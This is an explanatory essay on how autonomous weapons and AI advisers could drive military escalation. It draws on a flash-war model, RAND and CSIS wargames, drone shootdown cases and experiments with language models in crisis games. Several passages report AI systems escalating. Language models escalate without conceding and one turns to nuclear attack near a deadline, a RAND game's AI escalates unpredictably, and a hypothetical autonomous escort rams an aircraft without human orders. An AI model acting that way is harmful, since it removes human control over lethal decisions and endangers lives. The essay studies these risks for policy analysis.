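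By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the market, then stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds. The pause ended the fall, and the price steadied and began to rise when trading resumed. The fund's algorithm, which had set off the fall, had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling into the rising market until 2:51 p.m.

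A rate of 9 per cent would have been harmless in a calm market. Suppose each contract the fund sells leads other traders to trade *k* contracts within the same minute. The algorithm then sells 0.09 × *k* contracts in the next minute for every contract it sold in this one. Its selling fades if *k* is below about 11 and grows if *k* is higher. The value of *k* can easily exceed 11 when computers trade 27,000 contracts to acquire 200.

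*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints a similar warning from the regulators that high trading volume in a volatile market does not reliably show that buyers are available, and that interacting automated programs can quickly drive away the buyers who remain.

Soon after the final report, Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some in the industry doubted this explanation. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of individual trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the fall and behaved much as they had on the three previous days. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. These disputes concern who started the fall and how much each party added to it. Whichever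 account is right, the lesson for weapons is that several programs can each follow their owners' instructions and together produce a result that none of the owners wanted. Sarao's orders also suggest how an enemy could feed such programs false signals.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

A "flash war" would follow the same pattern, with weapons in place of sell orders. One side's software would detect a hostile act and respond, the other side's software would respond to that, and the exchange would grow before anyone in either government understood how it began. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely. It also points out that rule-based software tends to perform poorly in situations its programmers did not foresee, and a crisis between two automated forces would almost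 certainly be such a situation.

A simple model shows what a runaway requires. Suppose the first state strikes with force of size *x*. The second answers with *a* times what it received, and the first answers that with *b* times what it received. These two answers make one full round, so:

*size of the first state's strike after n full rounds = (ab)ⁿ × x*

If each side responds with 20% more force than it received, *a* and *b* are both 1.2, and each round multiplies the force by 1.44. Ten rounds multiply it by about 38. If each side responds with 10% less, *a* and *b* are both 0.9, and ten rounds reduce the force to about an eighth of its original level.

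Two states could over-respond even if neither government were aggressive. If both instructed their software to reply in kind, and each side's sensors overestimated the damage by 20 per cent, *a* and *b* would both be 1.2, although each government would believe its response was proportionate.

Whether the strikes grow depends only on the product of the two sides' multipliers, so one side can stop the growth alone. If one state always answers with 1.2 times the force it received and the other answers with 0.8 times, the product is 0.96, and after ten rounds the strikes have about two thirds of their original force. But the more restrained state is hit harder than it hits back in every round, and few governments would program their weapons in advance to accept that.

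The model so far leaves out time. Ten rounds take three minutes and 20 seconds if each lasts 20 seconds, and two and a half days if each lasts six hours. If ministers need three hours to learn of the fighting, meet and order a halt, then with six-hour rounds their order goes out halfway through the first round. With 20-second rounds, 540 rounds could pass before the order, and the 38-fold growth would be complete before most of the ministers had heard the news. If both sides answer with 0.9, however, the exchange dies away within minutes even with 20-second rounds, so a runaway needs both over-response and short rounds.

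Armed forces have strong reasons to shorten each round of action and response. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that military advantage now comes less from the amount of force than from how quickly, reliably and coherently a military can generate it. Governments can do more to limit over-response, because its size depends on instructions they can choose and sensors they can test. The historical record is also mildly reassuring, since Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. But people made the decisions in those cases, usually with hours to do so.

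### The speed of real weapons

The model lets strikes grow without limit, but a real arsenal runs out. After ten minutes of 20-second rounds with *a* and *b* at 1.2, a strike would be more than 56,000 times its original size. A ship that carries 96 missiles and opens with a single one would fire about 85 in its first ten salvos, leaving too few for the eleventh, which calls for 38. A trader's computer doesn't have this limit because it can sell the same contract repeatedly.

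Distance also limits how quickly the two sides can exchange fire. Each round consists of two missile flights, one in each direction. Even if the software responds instantly, missiles flying at a kilometre a second can complete a round in 20 seconds only if they start within 10 km of their targets. If the two forces are 1,000 km apart, each flight takes nearly 17 minutes and ten rounds take about five and a half hours. That gives leaders time to intervene if they can still communicate with their weapons. Critics of the flash-war idea conclude that faster software makes little difference to a long-range war, because most of the time is spent waiting for weapons to arrive.

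The objection is weaker when the weapons act as fast as the software. Cyberattacks cross the world in a fraction of a second, and a program can repeat them at almost no cost. Fukuda, in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, argues that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare must leave people out of the loop because waiting for a person would cause a critical delay. The objection is also weaker in close-range fighting. Tanks already carry automatic systems that shoot at incoming rockets, and two drone swarms, or two groups of warships in a narrow strait, could be close enough for each exchange of attack and response to take well under a minute. Fukuda worries less about purely defensive systems of this kind than about offensive ones, because the defensive systems fire at missiles, not people.

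A short clash could still have strategic effects. An automated cyber exchange might spill into networks that also carry nuclear orders, which the other side could mistake for preparation for a first strike. The two governments would then face an ordinary crisis, with time to think, but one that neither chose to begin. Limited ammunition does little to reduce the danger. The imaginary ship with 96 missiles stops firing after about three minutes because it has almost none left, and its government must then face an angry opponent while its own ship can no longer defend itself properly.

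### Why nobody can pause a war

The pause in Chicago worked because one company ran the market. Its computers received every order and could stop all of them at once, and the company had no stake in whether prices rose or fell. The pause was automatic because a person could not have acted quickly enough. Exchanges call this kind of safeguard a circuit breaker. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares.

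No neutral body has this kind of power over a war. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs hours or days to agree on one, any of its five permanent members can veto the demand, and it cannot switch off a state's weapons. A government can build a pause into its own weapons, which in the model sets *b* to zero during the pause. This ends the exchange if the other side's weapons only react, but if the other side has planned further attacks, the paused weapons will not respond to them.

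Two rivals could avoid this risk by pausing together, but each would have to trust that the other's software had stopped. Rules they agree on in peacetime would be easier to check. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise on such safety rules for uncrewed craft.

Markets also have ways of recovering that wars lack. When a sound company's share price falls by half, people who took no part in the selling have a reason to buy. Casualties give nobody a comparable reason to step in, and they usually increase the demand for revenge. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A government cannot reverse the deaths from a missile strike, though it can pay compensation, as the United States did after shooting down Iran Air 655.

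### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame that is the closest thing to a trial of the flash-war idea with human players. It is set in a future East Asia dominated by China, which the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against. Every side has AI and autonomous weapons in large numbers, and the players could set how much autonomy their systems had. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would also lead to escalation at machine speed.

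Fukuda, drawing on the RAND report, recounts the game move by move:

| Opening act | What followed |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region | The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders; the effect is small because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode | China watches and does nothing |
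| On the instructions of its AI, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The American players are bewildered and see no point in the move; the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port; an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks | The United States and Japan send out anti-submarine forces |
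| China shoots down uncrewed, autonomous anti-submarine aircraft | The United States and Japan sink a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, the first deaths of the game |
| China fires a full-scale missile attack at the American and Japanese fleets near the islands | The fleets suffer damage and casualties and withdraw out of range; China declares victory |

The game ended there. The American players said that if it had gone on, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

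RAND concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong adds that the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. Fukuda's account supports Wong's point about surprise more than RAND's conclusion about speed. The American players had time to puzzle over the lone destroyer, but they did not know why the AI had sent it, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to ask. The American and Japanese players deliberately sank the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, so this sequence was not a flash war, in which software reacts to software without human decisions.

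The wargame did include a series of acts that looked safer to the side committing them than to their targets. China's players may have thought that sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk because nobody would die. The United States and Japan responded with an attack that killed a crew. Before the game, the RAND team had speculated that robots might destroy one another while nobody cared or even noticed. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames about shooting down drones examine this difference between crewed and uncrewed losses more systematically.

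RAND explains the outcome by whether people or machines make each side's decisions, and whether people or machines are present in the fighting. It considers escalation least likely when people decide and machines are exposed, because people can hold back and losing a machine gives them less reason for revenge. It considers the reverse, when machines decide and people are exposed, the most dangerous combination. In the game, the United States and Japan were close to the first arrangement and China was close to the second, because China left many decisions to its AI but had modernised slowly and still sent crews to sea.

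The safer arrangement let China decide when the conflict would escalate, because the United States and Japan held back while people made their decisions. Fukuda thinks both allies must account for this problem when they decide how to keep people in the loop. China, the more automated side, had the initiative for most of the game, which complicates the argument that automation deprives a government of choices. China's choices narrowed only when it lost a submarine crew and its players felt compelled to retaliate, so at that point the loss of the crew limited China more than its software did.

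### Signals in the game

The players also changed how autonomously their systems operated to show resolve, as the United States and Japan did with their missile defences near the Senkakus. Sacks explains that a state that openly puts a weapon into autonomous mode shows determination by giving up human control over the decision to fire.

The signal is hard to verify because a warship looks the same in either mode. An opponent has to rely on the owner's word for the setting, and the owner has a strong incentive to exaggerate. In the game, China only watched the exercise, which may mean that the signal deterred China for the moment or that it made no impression. A state that sends such a signal also limits its own ability to respond, because its officers give up the chance to judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat.

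RAND found that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which agrees with Leys's argument that the deaths of soldiers make a commitment credible. But RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, which Leys would not have predicted. Both findings are tentative. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This would be serious because an offer to stop tends to be harder to notice than an attack and depends more on context.

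These findings come from one game. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. Different players might have ignored the lone destroyer or negotiated after the cargo ship sank. The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what the players and organisers assumed about them. The players also took turns around a table, at human speed, so the game was poorly suited to detecting an exchange that would be over in three minutes.

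### A controlled experiment on rivals' AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues more broadly that claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody has properly tested them. In early 2023 the think tank ran its own games as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised Green, a fictional nuclear power. Purple, a rival nuclear power, was threatening Green's ally. The players were split into two groups, whose briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group's estimate described the AI's capabilities as known, and the other's described them as unknown.

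In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military force. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and none relied on force alone. The group that did not know what Purple's AI could do favoured more diplomatic contact to clear up the uncertainty, which is the opposite of what the flash-war argument would suggest.

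Players in the other group worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS replies that software that learns from past data would seldom make this mistake, because surveillance flights are common and wars are rare. This may be true of a system that estimates probabilities, but it applies less to one that follows a fixed rule, such as firing on anything that comes within a certain distance.

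The experiment gives only limited support to opponents of the flash-war idea. With about 15 players in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. CSIS had also scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis got worse whatever the players did, which meant the two sides' reactions to each other could not cause a spiral. The players were deciding how to respond to a state that owned AI, rather than trying to control autonomous weapons of their own.

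### Experts and language models as decision-makers

A larger experiment did give its players an autonomous weapon. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a simulated confrontation near Taiwan between a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels.

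In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Each team then learned either that China was seeking to escalate or that it was trying to preserve the status quo, and had to plan a response.

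China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no significant effect. If real officials behave the same way, they may approve an unreliable weapon on much the same terms as a reliable one, and their room to respond after an accident will depend heavily on how the other side reacts to it. The misfire was scripted, so the game did not test how the weapon itself would behave.

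The researchers had large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the newer GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, although all three models also tended to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

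Several later studies have tested newer language models as decision-makers or advisers in simulated crises. They provide no direct evidence about weapons, because the software that defends a ship against missiles is much narrower than a language model and can take only a few actions. But governments may consult language models about when to release autonomous weapons and how to respond to an attack, so the models' tendencies could affect *a* and *b*.

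*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier simulation that is the starting point for much of this work. Language models played eight countries over 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern.

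In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing what the other had chosen. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and the options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and high credibility on both sides sped up the conflict when it should have deterred it. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made a concession or withdrew. Attacks on the scale of all-out nuclear war were rare but did occur.

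Deadlines greatly changed the models' results. Claude won every open-ended game against the other two models but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won three quarters of those with a limit. Payne found that one model, passive in open-ended games, became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at an approaching deadline. The deadlines were part of the fictional scenario and did not reduce the models' computing time. This suggests that an AI adviser may recommend more violent action when time appears to be running out in a crisis.

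*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of whole games. The models read 76 crisis scenarios in many variants and chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers were one of the two nuclear options, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random choice. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

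The contrast with Payne's games may mean that repeated exchanges lead AI models to escalate in a way that single questions do not, as the response model would suggest. But the two studies also used different AI models, scenarios and instructions, so comparing them cannot show whether repeated exchanges caused the difference. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, from September 2026, argues that small, uncontrolled runs cannot explain why AI players escalate, and calls for games that researchers design and repeat like scientific experiments.

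In the single-question study, Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. An official with only five minutes might ask once and miss the disagreement that someone with an hour could notice by asking several times.

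## Shootdowns of uncrewed aircraft, and whether they leave governments more options

When one state destroys another's uncrewed aircraft, the owner often protests or says nothing. It is more likely to retaliate if the aircraft had a crew. This difference is the best evidence against the argument that autonomous weapons could limit a state's options, because a government that doesn't feel bound to retaliate has more responses to choose from. However, almost all of the evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft, not autonomous ones.

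### Two shootdowns near the Syrian border

On 16 October 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a drone that had entered Turkey's airspace near the Syrian border. They had warned it three times, according to The Peninsula's *Turkey shoots down drone* (2015), and the US military saw "all indications" that it was Russian. The Quint's *Turkish Jet Shot Down Unidentified Drone Near Syria* reports that Russia's defence ministry said all its drones were operating "as planned". Moscow took no visible action against Turkey.

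On 24 November a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft near the same border, killing one of its two crew. Turkey told the UN that the aircraft had ignored ten warnings and had been in its airspace for 17 seconds (Fortune, 2015). President Vladimir Putin called the attack a "stab in the back by the accomplices of terrorists" (Burrows, 2015, *Moscow reacts with fury*). Four days later he signed a sanctions decree (Osborn and Devitt, 2015, *Putin, citing national security, signs Turkey sanctions decree*). According to the American Society of International Law, the decree banned charter flights and package holidays to Turkey, stopped Russian employers from extending Turkish workers' contracts and ended visa-free travel. Russia also bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but it did not attack Turkey itself.

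*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this contrast. The two cases involved the same states and the same border, and occurred less than six weeks apart. Turkey also applied much the same policy to both aircraft. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish jets shot down drone near Syrian border* explains that Turkey had adopted strict rules of engagement in 2012, after Syria shot down one of its jets, and had since shot down a Syrian helicopter, jet and drone.

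The two incidents also differed in other ways. The jet was far more valuable than the drone, it was the second loss in a short time, and Moscow never admitted that the drone was Russian. But that denial was possible partly because the drone had no crew, since a government can disown wreckage much more easily than a dead or captured pilot.

In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. A summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed as a result. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg suggests that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone, because Washington would have ignored the loss and Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion.

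### The strike that Trump cancelled

In June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump ordered a retaliatory strike. According to The Forge, he cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he was worried about escalation and proportionality. Trump wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference.

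Press reports then described an American cyber operation against Iran. The Forge lists its targets as radar installations and missile batteries, while a New York Times report that Lin-Greenberg cites describes damage to Iran's ability to target oil tankers. Either way, the operation gave Washington an option between an airstrike and doing nothing.

The Forge counts Iran's shootdown of an American drone as evidence that drones cause escalation. In its account, Iranian leaders thought that destroying an uncrewed aircraft would change little, and the American reaction proved them wrong. But Iran's leaders were counting on the lack of a crew to limit the response, and Trump cancelled the strike for much that reason. The strike was less than an hour away when he did, so the absence of a crew made restraint easier but did not guarantee it.

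Deaths do not make retaliation certain either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States responded with a massive mobilisation, which Lin-Greenberg contrasts with the milder reactions to lost drones. President Nixon sent warships but never struck North Korea.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Before the Global Hawk was shot down in June 2019, Lin-Greenberg, now a political scientist at MIT and the commander of a US Air Force reserve squadron, had used wargames to compare responses to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes the games, which 28 people with military experience played at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. Each of the seven teams of three to five people acted as a planning cell in an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response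 to a senior commander.

In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, is in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg told four randomly chosen teams that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three teams received an otherwise identical scenario in which it was an MC-12 Liberty and its crew of four had died.

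All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Among the teams that lost a drone, one moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another wanted to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighters to escort future drones. A third chose a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force.

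Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and looked for two kinds of explanation in the players' discussions. The practical explanation is that a drone is a smaller loss, so there is less need to weaken the enemy or protect a reputation for resolve. The emotional explanation is that people get less angry when a machine is destroyed. Players on the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill for the Predator, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Players discussed practical considerations more than anger.

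The drone teams took the loss more seriously than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Several players worried that Katunia would attack a crewed aircraft next if the United States did nothing. They chose measures such as escorts and protests because these seemed to let them respond without starting a war.

Players whose teams had lost a crew considered similar measures but usually rejected them. On one team, a cyber officer proposed moving forces into position and using them only if Katunia continued its attacks. An Air Force aviator objected that Katunia would conclude it could shoot down Americans with impunity, and the team decided to strike one missile site. On another team, a Marine dismissed an embargo because it would make the United States look weak. The United States could still have taken these milder steps, but most players no longer considered them acceptable. In this sense, using a drone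 left the government more options.

With only seven teams, Lin-Greenberg does not attempt statistical inference, but the split would be unlikely by chance. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be 35 possible combinations of those three teams. Only one consists of the three teams that had lost a crew, so the probability of this split is about 3 per cent.

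Everyone aboard the crewed aircraft in the game died, so the game cannot separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American military officers addresses this problem by describing a similar shootdown and varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose weaker responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

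Price could explain part of the remaining difference, since an MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million. But the Global Hawk cost far more than either, and Trump still thought its loss did not justify the strike. A more serious limitation is that Katunia's actions followed a script and the teams planned only one response. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state loses drones repeatedly, especially if it has few of them.

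### Restraint after a loss, risk before it

Governments that expect a mild reaction to the loss of a drone may start more confrontations. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when others will bear the consequences. Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones lead states to use force in more situations but make the resulting incidents less likely to grow into wider conflicts. Vercesi, in an account of a 2026 talk of the same title, calls this restraining effect "escalation control". A publisher's description reproduced by the bookseller Woodslane gives two further reasons for this effect: drones gather intelligence that may prevent a serious conflict, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour.

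Both effects may have been present in March 2023, when a Russian fighter over the Black Sea tried to dump fuel on the sensors of an American Reaper drone and collided with it. The Forge, following the researcher Jonathan Panter, infers that Russian commanders took the risk because no American was aboard. The United States protested and published video but did not retaliate with force. A better explanation than moral hazard is that Russian commanders expected a smaller penalty for hitting a drone. Moral hazard in the strict sense doesn't quite fit the Russian side, because its own pilot was in danger.

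In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone, and the clash widened. After losing an F-16 to Syrian missiles, Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the fighting continued until Russia intervened. The Forge argues that Iran would not have sent a crewed aircraft against Israel's defences, and so attributes the whole sequence to moral hazard.

This case is broadly consistent with the argument that states show restraint after losing a remotely controlled aircraft, because that argument concerns the state that loses the drone, and Iran did not openly retaliate. But Israel had found an armed aircraft in its airspace, and the absence of a pilot did not make the threat any smaller. Israel's widest attacks came after it lost a crewed jet, an F-16. Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's book, notes that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's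 air defences even though the jet's pilot survived.

A 2016 survey measured both effects with the same questions. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans whether they would approve of three actions in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

| Action | Approval if the aircraft is a drone | Approval if it has a crew |
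|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft into disputed territory | about 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the rival's next one, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

Treating these percentages as probabilities gives a rough idea of which effect is larger:

*chance that one flight leads to retaliation = chance that the rival shoots it down × chance that the owner then retaliates*

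The chance that a mission leads to retaliation is 0.72 × 0.23, or about 17 per cent, for a drone and 0.45 × 0.64, or about 29 per cent, for a crewed aircraft. Drones therefore lead to less retaliation overall unless a government sends them at least 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft. The survey answers suggest a ratio of only about 1.2, but approval in a survey does not reliably predict how often a government would fly a cheap aircraft with no crew.

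The result also depends on how much more readily the other side shoots at drones. In the CNAS survey, approval for shooting down a drone was 1.6 times as high as approval for shooting down a crewed aircraft. Alnajar reports that officers in one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed Su-25. If the calculation used five instead of 1.6, a drone flight would be about 1.8 times as likely as a crewed one to lead to retaliation.

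In the CNAS survey, the 656 experts' views on retaliation were close to the American public's. Among the 263 Indian respondents, however, willingness to retaliate did not differ significantly in the statistical sense between the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. They were also much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a drone. CNAS suggests that long experience of border conflict may explain this. If so, restraint may be weakest between rivals that clash often, where it would matter most.

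Alnajar's main criticism is that the book never assesses how much violence results overall when incidents are more frequent but less escalatory. Lin-Greenberg concedes in the book that drones also make it harder to find a negotiated settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each expects to win half of it on average by fighting but to suffer losses worth 20. Each state then expects to gain 30 from a fight, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them between 30 and 70. If drones reduce the losses to 5, each expects to gain 45, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to between 45 and 55. Being able to fight with smaller losses gives a government more ways to act in the short run, but may leave it with fewer acceptable ways to end the dispute.

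The war in Ukraine has since provided more cases. MIT News notes that when three Russian fighters entered Estonia's airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. By contrast, NATO countries usually try to shoot down drones. A French jet shot one down over Latvia in June 2026 (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). In September 2026, NATO jets shot down another over Lithuania that was probably carrying explosives and had been in the country's airspace for about half an hour (Associated Press, 2026, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace after bloc warns strikes will*).

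No fighting between NATO and Russia followed these shootdowns. But some of the drones were Ukrainian, including ones shot down over Estonia and Latvia, as Weeks (2026) reports in *NATO Fighter Jets Shoot Down Drone In Lithuanian Airspace*. Ukraine had no reason to attack countries that supported it, so those cases are weak evidence about restraint between enemies. They do show that governments will shoot at a drone that may belong to a friendly country, a risk they would hardly take with a crewed aircraft.

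### Soldiers as a guarantee

A government can often ignore the loss of a machine, but this freedom can make its promises less credible. During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling asked what a small American garrison on an ally's soil could do against a mass invasion, and answered that, "bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would probably draw the United States into the war even if the garrison could not stop the attack, which is why strategists call it a tripwire force.

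Leys applies this to Korea in one scenario, where a congressional report recommends replacing American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with autonomous robotic sentries. This would save money and put fewer American lives at risk, and politicians on the left and right support it. South Korea welcomes the sentries but wants the soldiers to stay, because an American president could accept the loss of robots. If South Korea had less trust in the American promise to defend it, it might build up its own forces and perhaps acquire nuclear weapons.

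When Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone in 2019, the lack of American casualties made it easier for Trump to cancel a retaliatory strike. Seoul might worry that if North Korea attacked autonomous sentries, the lack of casualties could also make it easier for a US president to decide against defending South Korea. Washington would have more options after such an attack, but North Korea might be more willing to attack because it knew this.

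Leys prefers to deploy robots alongside soldiers, which might make the commitment slightly stronger because the garrison could fight better. Programming the sentries to strike North Korea automatically would also strengthen the commitment, but only by taking the decision away from the president. RAND tentatively found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which supports Leys's concern. The size of the effect is uncertain because political scientists disagree about how much small tripwire forces deter. An attacker may expect to win before reinforcements arrive, however many soldiers die at the start.

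### When the aircraft acts on its own

Leys's air-patrol scenario describes a similar incident involving autonomous weapons. China announces an air defence identification zone, an area in which it demands that aircraft identify themselves, over disputed islands in the South China Sea. The United States rejects the claim and sends a piloted F-35 fighter escorted by four autonomous armed drones. A Chinese drone flies dangerously close. One escort's software classifies the F-35 as in danger, but the aircraft are too close together for the escort to shoot, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols.

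Leys expects less escalation than if a pilot had died, and compares the public outcry in January 2016, when Iran detained ten American sailors, with the muted reaction that December, when China seized an American underwater drone. But leaders may send patrols they would not have risked with pilots, and neither side can know how the other's software will behave. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over patrols more likely but less dangerous, which is close to what Lin-Greenberg later found for remotely piloted aircraft.

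That conclusion depends on the escort hitting another drone. The Predator in the wargame and the Global Hawk were unarmed surveillance aircraft, but the American escort in Leys's scenario attacks without a human order. If a piloted Chinese aircraft had flown as close, the escort's software might have rammed it too. China would then have lost a pilot, and evidence from drone losses would no longer be a guide to its likely reaction.

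People may also react more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation more justified when the weapon used AI than when it had only human operators. This weakens Leys's suggestion that governments could treat a malfunction as a reason to back down. However, the study also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence.

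Restraint after the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft depends on people deciding how to respond. Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019, and Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour. An autonomous aircraft with orders to defend itself or its companions could return fire before its government learned of the attack. The government could forbid this and keep the freedom to ignore a loss, but it would lose aircraft that might have survived by shooting first. Lin-Greenberg's findings should apply to an unarmed or strictly passive machine much as they do to a Predator, but they are a poor guide to a weapon that can kill someone in response to an attack.

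Lin-Greenberg, quoted in MIT News, asks what will happen "when more drones are more autonomous". No published wargame has yet repeated the Dakastan comparison with an aircraft that fires on its own. A direct test would keep the same shootdown but tell some teams that their drone had already returned fire and killed the Katunian missile crew. Those teams would have to plan for an enemy that had suffered deaths, even though their own side had lost only a drone.

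## Weapons that cannot be called back: a submarine scenario and autonomous drones in Ukraine

Donald Trump was able to cancel the June 2019 strike on Iran because his order could still reach the forces about to carry it out. A weapon with no working link to headquarters would have attacked anyway. Armed forces increasingly want weapons that work without such a link, because their enemies have become good at cutting it.

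### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A drone flown by radio has to receive commands from its pilot and send back video. An enemy can jam either signal, or trace the pilot's transmissions and attack the pilot. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids both problems. But the cable's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry and how long it can fly, as CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains.

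The alternative is to have onboard software do the pilot's job. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. If one piloted drone in ten hits its target, a unit that switched would need about three drones per hit instead of ten.

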